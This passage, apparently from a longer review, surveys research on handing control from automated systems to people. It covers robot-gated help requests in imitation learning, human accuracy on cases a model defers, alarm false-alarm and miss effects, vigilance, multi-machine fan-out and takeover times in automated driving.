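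Hoque and colleagues compared four methods. SafeDAgger calls the person when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from theirs. LazyDAgger uses the same kind of prediction, but with a stricter condition for returning control to the robot and, in this study, a higher threshold for calling the person. With HG-DAgger, the person watches all three robots and decides when to step in, so they did not play the card game. The last column gives the supervisor's burden, which is the number of steps under human control plus a switching delay $L$ (assumed here to be 10 steps) for each intervention.

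| Method | Interventions | Steps under human control | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Burden if $L=10$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – | 304 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 455 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 320 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 258 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure in the table. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as any other robot-gated method, but its interventions were shorter, at about 11 steps each compared with about 22 for the other two. The burden figure for HG-DAgger is too low because it leaves out the time the person spent watching.

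A budget of this kind limits how often the robots request help, but not how long they need it, so even a small budget can leave the person with a lot of work. Each session lasted 350 steps, so the three robots had 1,050 steps between them, and ThriftyDAgger requested help in fewer than 1 per cent of these. Yet the person was controlling a robot for 179 of the 350 steps, or about half the session.

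Participants also rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5, using two questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Both ratings were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger and higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Participants found it hard to track three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and complained that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in nearly identical situations. The ratings therefore favour methods that interrupt people less, but they don't show that ThriftyDAgger's measures of novelty and risk made the work feel easier than LazyDAgger's prediction did.

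A slow response wasted time but could not cause an accident, because the simulator paused until the person in control pressed a key, and a robot waiting for help stood still. A person who needed several seconds to understand the situation could therefore do as well as one who understood it at once, which would not be true of someone taking over a moving car.

None of the four conditions left the robots to work alone, so the study doesn't measure how much human help improved their performance. A separate test with one robot comes closer to measuring this. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts when it could call a person. A real surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. So when ThriftyDAgger asked for help, the person could usually do what the robot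 couldn't.

The timing of the handover mattered too. The robot trained with LazyDAgger succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts alone and only 11 of 20 with human help, so access to a capable person made little difference. The robot trained with a version of ThriftyDAgger that lacked the novelty measure succeeded in 49 of 100 attempts alone and 12 of 20 with help. The samples are small and each method trained a different robot policy, but the results fit the idea that a skilled helper adds little if the trigger misses the moments when help is needed.

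### Letting the person choose the moment

With one robot to watch, HG-DAgger also succeeded in all 20 attempts, and the person controlled the robot for 17 steps per attempt, compared with 21 for ThriftyDAgger. When the robots worked alone, the one trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts, compared with 73 for the one trained with ThriftyDAgger. But when a person was there to help, ThriftyDAgger completed more tasks than HG-DAgger only when that person had to divide their attention between three robots. This suggests that a person's judgement about when to step in can be good enough if the person has time to watch the robot.

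The best evidence on that point comes from stroke treatment, in which doctors steer a thin wire through the arteries to a blocked vessel. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026), 11 radiologists and two medical students did part of this procedure in a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries. They operated a robot from another room while watching X-ray images. An AI trained in simulation could also steer the wire.

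| Who steered | Reached the target (%) |
|---|---:|
| AI alone | 23 |
| AI pushed the wire, person rotated it | 38 |
| AI steered one fixed section, person did the rest | 92 |
| Person switched the AI on and off at will | 97 |
| Person controlled the robot | 95 |
| Person moved the wire by hand | 100 |

The AI had succeeded in 81 per cent of simulated runs, so most of its skill did not carry over to the physical model. There, the person was far better than the AI. Giving the person the final say made up for the AI's poor performance, but the combination was not detectably better than the person alone. Each participant had only six runs with the two versions in which the AI took over steering completely, so the gap between 92 and 97 per cent amounts to about two runs. Sharing control did not save a significant amount of time either. Participants rated their workload lowest when the AI could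 take over the steering, but no difference between any two methods was statistically significant. Working by hand was fastest, though participants always did it last, when they had the most practice.

When participants could switch the AI on and off, they most often switched it on at the start, in the arch of the aorta. They often took control back near a fork where the wire tends to enter the wrong artery, or after it had entered a wrong branch. The AI never recovered from a wrong turn by itself, but a person could see the error on the screen, pull the wire back and try again. Fischer and colleagues therefore tested people under good conditions for stepping in, especially as the participants were mostly experts and had only one machine to watch. Errors that are hard to see or impossible to reverse would leave less room for human judgement.

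People also start the interventions in much recent work on training real robots. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person corrects a robot arm as it learns tasks such as assembling gears. When the person steps in, the method lowers its estimates for up to ten of the actions just before the intervention. The arm receives ten commands per second, so this assumes that the person reacts within about a second of the mistake. If they take longer, the method may penalise harmless actions and miss the one that caused the trouble.

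*AURA* (2026) reports a pilot field test of a wheeled robot on 16 pavement routes totalling about 2.8 km. People stepped in whenever safety required it, so the robot could complete every route with any of the methods tested. The researchers therefore compared the share of time people operated the robot and the number of emergency interventions per 100 metres. AURA needed the least human effort, but these measures don't distinguish unnecessary interventions from those that prevented a collision.

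### People's accuracy on the cases a model defers

A handover can also affect how well people decide. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model sorted images with animals from empty ones and deferred those it was least reliable on. The researchers showed 198 people 80 deferred images each, with a message that gave the model's prediction, said that the model had deferred, or did both or neither.

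Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message and 61.9 per cent when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but they did not test this. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy. On images that the model had got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

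Even without seeing the model's prediction, people did poorly on the images it got wrong. They classified 50.5 per cent of those correctly, compared with 66.3 per cent of the images the model got right. The experiment used equal numbers of both, but in practice the model would be right on 57.7 per cent of the images it deferred. With that mix, people would be right about 60 per cent of the time, only two points more than the model.

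In the earlier records that the researchers used to choose the deferral rule, individual volunteers did much better, and were right on 96 per cent of all images. But most images are easy, so that average is a poor guide to accuracy on the hard ones. The participants were also members of the public with brief training. Two experts took the same test, and both did better when they knew the model had deferred.

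The other cases the model defers can also matter. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral methods pass on a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of the training images belonged to the rarer class. Three methods that each deferred about a tenth of all cases deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of that class.

To see how an uneven mix affects people, the researchers had 226 participants classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. Participants recognised 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but the group shown nine-tenths smooth images recognised only 62 per cent, although the images came from the same pool. That group's overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the balanced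 group. The change in the mix alone would have lowered overall accuracy only to about 73 per cent if the group had classified each type of galaxy as accurately as the balanced group did.

Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In an exploratory analysis of the uneven groups, the longer such a run lasted, the more likely participants were to be wrong when they switched. In an earlier experiment that Pesenti and colleagues cite, however, people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on deferred cases than on random ones.

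In the galaxy experiment, the choice of cases changed people's accuracy, which the theory of learning to defer treats as fixed. A designer who measures people's accuracy on a balanced sample and then sends them an unbalanced one will overestimate $V_H$, even if neither the people nor the individual images change.

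## Laboratory studies of alarms and of supervising several machines

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 20 of them need a person. A trigger catches 90 per cent of those 20 and also fires at 5 per cent of the other decisions. It makes 18 useful requests and 499 needless ones, so only 3.5 per cent of its requests are useful. If each request takes a person a minute, handling them all takes more than eight and a half hours a day.

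Catching all 20 decisions that needed a person would hardly help, because only 20 of 519 requests would be useful, less than 4 per cent. For half the requests to be useful, the trigger could fire needlessly in only 18 of the 9,980 decisions that didn't need a person, a false-alarm rate of about 0.18 per cent. The absence of a request is much more informative than a request in this example, since only 2 of the 9,483 decisions without a request needed a person.

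Network security analysts already have to investigate large numbers of automated alerts one by one, and most of the alerts are false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is getting on with other work while it is silent. According to one theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range.

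A quarter of the students had no alarm, and a quarter had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60 per cent of the 80 trials. One alarm never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, sensitivity ($d'$) measures how well the students told failures from normal readings.

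| Alarm | Time to report a failure (s) | Time to report after a true alarm (s) | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.82 | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

Students who had experienced false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They did worse than students with no alarm, even though more than half of their alarms were real. They also tracked the target less accurately before any alarm had sounded, so false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), frequent false alarms also drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

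Frequent misses did not make the students complacent. They responded to true alarms as fast as the group with the perfect alarm and caught about 95 per cent of the failures that their alarm missed. Watching the gauge more closely made their tracking worse. But these students expected misses, and the gauge failed in half the trials. Complacency is more likely when an aid has worked well for a long time before its first failure, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh argued in 1993. A trigger that misses one needed handover a month may therefore leave its supervisor less prepared than one that misses several a day.

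Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more damage. When Gérard and Manzey (2010) lowered the share of alarms that were true from 90 to 70 per cent, people followed alarms without checking about 25 per cent less often. Lowering how often silence correctly meant that all was well had the same effect on reliance, though this change was much smaller, from 98 to 93 per cent. Per percentage point, participants were more sensitive to misses.

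How people respond to false alarms also depends on whether they can check them. Manzey and colleagues (2014) had participants run a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. When participants could not check the alarms, many responded to nearly all of them or, if half or fewer were true, ignored nearly all of them. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again when they had more to do. An agent that shows the evidence behind its request may therefore get a better response, if the person has time to look at it.

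### The 70 per cent rule

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 per cent and warns that people may keep depending on an aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore it.

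This rule is a poor guide for handover triggers, because overall reliability combines false alarms and misses, which affect people differently. Dixon and colleagues' two imperfect alarms were equally reliable, but only the one with false alarms made students detectably worse at monitoring the gauge than students with no alarm. Overall reliability is also not very informative when the events are rare. The trigger in the opening example is right in about 95 per cent of its decisions, although nearly all of its requests are needless. A trigger that never fired would be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

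People adjust as they gain experience with an aid, but slowly. In maritime simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), participants' use of an aid rose gradually when its reliability improved and fell more sharply when it got worse. If people behave the same way with agents, a supervisor who has been annoyed by a trigger for weeks will not start paying attention to it again as soon as an update fixes it.

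### Watching for rare events

A person who watches the agent and decides when to step in doesn't need a trigger, but has to stay alert. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study this problem in 1943, after radar operators on aircraft had missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

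Many later experiments found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this work in *The vigilance decrement*. In Mackworth's own experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people detected a smaller proportion of targets when targets were rarer. A row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and the target was a disc slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a target ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. In the opening example, only 0.2 per cent of decisions need a person.

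Researchers still disagree about the cause of the decline. People might become worse at distinguishing targets from other events (a loss of sensitivity), or they might become more reluctant to report a target when unsure. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many tests produce too few false alarms to tell the two explanations apart.

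Suppose an observer detects 90 per cent of targets and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of other events. If the observer merely becomes more cautious and detects 80 per cent of targets, the false-alarm rate should fall to about 0.3 per cent. A test with 100 non-targets can't reliably detect that fall, so the results look like a loss of sensitivity.

Klein and Feltmate accept that this can produce false evidence of lost sensitivity, but they consider it unwarranted to conclude that no task causes a real loss. Some recent analyses instead attribute much of the decline to greater caution about responding and to lapses, in which people briefly stop attending. Designers could make supervisors less cautious by showing them the interventions they missed. That would not help during a lapse, but a break or an interruption might.

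### Losing track while the automation works

Someone who is awake and watching may still not understand the situation well enough to take over. Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness", which includes noticing what is happening, grasping what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can weaken a person's ability to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who then gets little practice but has to take over in the most difficult situations. The more reliable the automation, the less practice the person gets. Bainbridge based this argument on experience with industrial control rather than on an experiment.

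In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following a solution.

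If they are right, a handover request should give the person time to rebuild an understanding of the task. A loud chime can get someone's attention in a second, but they still need to find out what the agent has been doing for the past hour.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time ($NT$), which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time ($IT$), which is how long the person needs to get it working well again:

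$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

If a machine can run for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11, because the other ten machines keep running while the person helps one. If false alarms cut the time between requests to 2 minutes, the fan-out falls to 3, even though the machines are just as capable.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested a version of the formula by having groups of eight people race to search simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at once. It was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a way around. With fewer obstacles, it rose to 9.1 for the planning robots. When the simplest robots moved very fast, people could not keep even one going all the time.

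Olsen and Wood measured neglect times in advance, without a user, and these proved too optimistic because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to solve a problem. Interaction also seemed to take more effort as the number of active robots grew. Slowing one type of robot raised fan-out from 1.6 to 4.4, but also raised the calculated effort per interaction by about 40 per cent. Olsen and Wood suggest that people spent more time checking on robots and remembering what each was doing. This evidence is indirect, because they calculated effort from the fan-out formula, but it suggests that designers can't assume that interaction time measured with one machine will stay the same with ten.

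### When requests overlap

The formula assumes that each machine needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. Real requests arrive less regularly, so the table keeps the averages of 10 minutes and 1 minute but lets both times vary at random, following exponential distributions. It also assumes that the machines are independent and that the person takes requests in order.

| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Requests that find the person busy | Average wait before help starts |
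|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 28 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 65 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 129 seconds |

With 11 machines, nearly four in five requests have to wait, even though the person is idle a sixth of the time. Waits are short only if the person has a lot of spare time, which designers hope to avoid by assigning several machines to each person. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo likewise found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

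Waits get much longer if the machines' requests are not independent. If one event, such as a power cut, makes all 11 machines request help at once, the last one waits about 10 minutes. The average time between requests over a month could still be the same as with independent requests.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time ($WT$) to the formula:

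$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

In the first example, an average wait of 1 minute would reduce fan-out from 11 to 6. Waiting time includes time in the queue and time before the person notices that a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

They measured these delays with 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Time in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while time lost because the person hadn't noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the relative sizes of the delays are more informative than their lengths in seconds. In the busier sessions, including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped.

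The researchers inferred a loss of situation awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the person was doing nothing, but the person may have been thinking. Each version of the software had only three users, so the comparisons between versions are weak.

Even so, more automation did not always mean less awareness. The most automated version armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, and it had the smallest drop in predicted fan-out. People struggled most with a version that left arming and firing to them but highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that already needed help.

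## Driving experiments on how fast people resume control

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, most of the delay came before people noticed that a machine needed help. Driving researchers have mostly studied the next stage, when the request has sounded and the person is already at the controls. Much of their work concerns Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself within set limits and the driver may look away but must take over when asked.

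The 36 simulator studies that Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* follow similar procedures, though no single protocol. A participant first practises in the simulator for a few minutes, and this usually includes switching the automation on and off. The car then drives itself while the participant plays a game, reads or watches a video. To keep participants absorbed, some researchers reward points in the game or good answers. The participant then hears or sees an alert to take over, most often because a broken-down vehicle or roadworks block the lane ahead. The time budget, or how much warning the driver gets, averaged 6.7 seconds. Researchers record when the participant first steers or brakes. Some also record how close the car comes to the obstacle, and a few report crashes.

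### What the clock measures

Takeover time usually ends with the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) adopt this definition in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, and warn that other researchers stop timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel or press a button. Two of the studies they cite found that drivers took about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Having hands on the wheel is therefore a poor indication of whether the driver knows what to do next.

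A quick first input doesn't guarantee a good manoeuvre either. *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction* (Yan, Pichen and colleagues, 2024) combines results from 38 papers for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. It compares static hazards, such as a stopped vehicle, with moving ones, such as a car ahead that suddenly brakes. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the hazard if nothing changed.

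| Average | Static hazard | Moving hazard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time until hands are on the wheel (s) | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Time until first steering or braking input (s) | 2.49 | 2.32 |
| Time to collision (s) | 3.29 | 2.39 |
| Strongest braking (m/s²) | 4.4 | 6.1 |

Drivers responded slightly sooner to moving hazards, but they braked harder and came closer to a crash. The rows draw on different sets of papers, so subtracting one time from another would be meaningless. The moving hazards may also have left drivers less room. A designer who looked only at the time to first input would conclude that drivers cope slightly better with moving hazards.

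Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. In the simulator study *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured driving and eye movements after the automation had switched off, and estimated that drivers took about 15 seconds to resume control. They switched the automation off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. The second rule resembles a handover trigger that fires when the person, rather than the machine, seems to be losing track of the situation.

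The time a driver takes to understand the scene is harder to measure, because a driver can steer around an obstacle without having checked the next lane. Seven seconds is a common time budget for distracted drivers, but Gold and colleagues tested it in 2013 and noted that drivers still had poor situation awareness.

### The average over 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the most comprehensive figures on takeover time, with 520 average times from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each value is a group average, so the spread describes differences between experimental conditions, and individual drivers vary more.

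Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions from the same study to find out what makes people resume control faster or slower. Each of the last four rows of the table is based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time (s) |
|---|---:|
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 |
| Other task on a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 |
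| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | +0.49 |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

Because people take over faster with practice, the overall mean may understate how long drivers take in everyday use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. Someone whose car has driven them to work for a month without a takeover request is more like a participant in the first trial, and may be even slower, because the participant knew that something was likely to happen.

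Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though some studies compared groups whose average ages were about 50 years apart. In Körber and colleagues' (2016) experiment, young drivers with no other task took 3.32 seconds in medium traffic and older drivers took 3.41. Li and colleagues (2018) did find a difference, with younger drivers who had been reading taking 3.61 seconds and older ones taking 4.33. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may also be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

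### Why the average is a poor design figure

People take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Takeover times ranged from 0.87 seconds, when participants had to brake at a bright red stop sign, to an average of 19.8 seconds, when participants saw a 60-second countdown.

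Drivers can grip a steering wheel in less than 20 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking over, while one who is about to hit something grabs the wheel immediately. The average time from urgent trials is therefore shorter than drivers need to take over properly, and the average from relaxed trials is longer than they would need in an emergency. Some studies have found that drivers given little time respond quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently.

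Researchers also leave the slowest people out of the average in urgent trials, because a participant who doesn't react before the simulated crash has no takeover time to record. Suppose 18 of 20 drivers take over after 3 seconds on average, and the other two hit the obstacle at 7 seconds without touching the controls. The published mean would be 3 seconds, even though a tenth of the drivers crashed. If those two would have needed 12 seconds each, the mean for all 20 drivers would be 3.9 seconds.

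Even a complete average would be the wrong number to design for, because takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Suppose they follow a log-normal distribution, a standard choice for skewed data, with a mean of 3.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, close to what Körber and colleagues measured in medium traffic.

| Time budget (s) | Drivers who have not yet made an input |
|---:|---:|
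| 3.3 | 42% |
| 5.9 | 5% |
| 7.8 | 1% |
| 10.7 | 0.1% |

The last row still allows no time for the manoeuvre. The slowest drivers may take longer than this calculation implies, because it uses a curve fitted to alert volunteers, which doesn't account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a higher mean time had a larger spread (a correlation of 0.82), so adding a fixed safety margin to the mean covers fewer people in the conditions where drivers are slower on average. They state that their results can't show what time budget would be safe.

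Trials without urgency better reflect ordinary handovers, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over from a simulated car while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took substantially longer than drivers in earlier studies, and significantly longer when reading than when monitoring. According to EE World, the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers had a lot of practice and little time to become absorbed in the newspaper. A person an hour into a journey might well take longer.

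### How much time to give

If the average is not a safe time budget, designers need some other way to choose one. Liang and colleagues treat the budget as the sum of two parts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input to steady the car and carry out the manoeuvre, and it also has to allow for errors in the prediction. Across ten experiments that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. More than two-thirds of the recommended time therefore comes after most experiments stop timing. In the review's preprint a year earlier, Liang and colleagues (2025) had expected the ideal buffer to be "a small positive number".

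Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments differed in speed, traffic and participants, and partly because researchers disagreed about how much time is enough. Some looked for the shortest budget that kept crashes rare, while others asked people which they preferred. One experiment tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest to meet its limit on collisions. Another found that a seven-second budget suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

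Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits everyone, and propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget accordingly. Cameras could detect whether the driver is looking at the road, and sensors could detect where the driver's hands and feet are. The car has to make the prediction before it issues the takeover request, while it can still choose when to issue it. If the car predicts only the driver's average takeover time, the prediction will be too short roughly half the time, and the buffer has to cover the shortfall.

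#### Can a time budget be too long?

Liang and colleagues also argue that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, peak, and then slowly decline. They say a driver who gets a request long before anything is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Very long budgets may also make drivers less alert and more complacent, and make the handover inefficient and annoying.

The curve has not been measured yet, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to test it. They count comfort and efficiency as part of a good outcome, and they expect safety to stay high beyond the peak. The experiments they list offer little evidence that safety declines. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended the longest. Older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and found that the probability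 of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than 10 seconds. This suggests that extra time eventually stops helping, but not that it does harm.

A firmer reason not to make the time budget as long as possible is that the car has to foresee the problem earlier, which usually means more false alarms. The distance it covers in that time also grows quickly with speed, as the table shows for a car that does not slow down.

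| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.72 s (mean takeover time) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 7 s | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 s | 250 m | 542 m |

To give a driver ten seconds' warning, which is also the minimum in the international rules for Level 3 cars, the car must detect a problem 167 metres away in a traffic jam and 361 metres away on a fast motorway. A planned exit or the end of a mapped section is easy to foresee at that distance, but debris on the road is not. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend better sensors and communication between vehicles over new kinds of warning sound, which they expect to save little time.

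### What the driver was doing before

Shi and Bengler's meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance* (2022), found longer takeover times after non-driving activities that occupied the hands, blocked the view of the road or used mental skills unlike those of driving, though the effect of mental similarity was small. Zhang and colleagues also found that handheld devices lengthened takeover times by a large amount, while the mental demand of the task had no significant effect. Putting down a device takes time even when the task on it is easy. In two of the experiments that Soares and colleagues reviewed, drivers responded faster when the device was fixed to the dashboard than when they held it.

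Researchers disagree about whether drivers resume control better when the task they were doing resembles driving. A meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia found that other tasks did more harm when they made the same mental demands as driving, which makes sense if the two compete for the same resources. Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, objects that people in a Level 3 car switch from the other task to driving rather than doing both at once. Research on task switching suggests that changing to a similar task is easier.

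Shi tested this by having people play Tetris, read and summarise a text, or watch a documentary before taking over. Tetris, which she rated as the most similar to driving, led to the fastest takeovers, as her theory predicted, but the drivers' strongest braking and steering did not differ between activities. The takeover times support her explanation without ruling out others, because the activities differ in many ways besides their similarity to driving.

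Banning other activities during automated driving would remove one cause of slow takeovers but might add another, because drivers with nothing to do may get sleepy. In one study that Soares and colleagues describe, other tasks helped younger drivers stay awake and did not make their takeovers worse. Older drivers did not get this benefit, and their takeovers became worse, especially after complicated tasks. Another study found that longer periods of automated driving led to slower reactions and sharper swerves.

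One compromise is to ask for the driver's attention before asking them to take control. Shi describes a "request to monitor", which tells the driver to stop any other activity and watch the road about a minute before the handover. The driver can then put down the phone, look around and decide what to do while the car is still driving itself. This works only for foreseeable handovers.

### Crashes and failures without warning

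Few researchers report whether the takeover succeeded. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 studies, all of which reported takeover times, but only eight reported crash rates. Four of those eight had no crashes. In the others, crash rates ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on the time budget, the non-driving task and where drivers had been looking. In one study, drivers classed as high-risk from their gaze patterns crashed in 45.0 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for low-risk drivers. Researchers designed these emergencies to be difficult, so the rates don't show how often real handovers end in a crash.

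Soares and colleagues also sorted experimental conditions into groups with similar features. Two groups had almost the same average takeover time, about 2.6 seconds, but the average crash rate was 15.4 per cent in one and 1.7 per cent in the other. Compulsory tasks were more common in the group with more crashes. Only 18 conditions in the two groups had crash data, and the experiments differed in other ways, so the cause of the difference in crash rates is uncertain. Still, the comparison shows that takeover time can be a poor substitute for counting crashes.

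Experiments without a takeover request most closely resemble the case of an agent that doesn't detect its own mistake. Six of the 36 studies used no request, and one compared trials with and without one. When there is no request, researchers measure response time from when the danger becomes visible or the car begins to behave oddly.

DeGuzman and colleagues compared drivers who met a known limit of the system with drivers who met a malfunction. Those who met the known limit spent more time looking at the road and the instruments before the failure, and took over sooner. In a study by Louw and colleagues, where the automation failed silently, drivers with another task accounted for 70 per cent of lane departures. Such departures were more common on bends, where a drifting car leaves a distracted driver little time to look up.

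In Zhang and colleagues' data, a request shortened takeover times by 0.58 seconds within studies that tested takeovers both with and without one. The averages across all studies show the opposite pattern, at 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 seconds without, probably because experiments without requests mostly involved simpler automation, which requires the driver to watch the road. There is much less evidence on failures without a request when the car has indicated that the driver may read.

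### Real roads and hidden drivers

Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a collision safely, but people know that they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to react. In Zhang and colleagues' combined model, the realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover time. That is mildly reassuring, but even a simulator on a moving platform doesn't put people in real danger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators are better at showing what makes people slower than at predicting how long they will take on a road.

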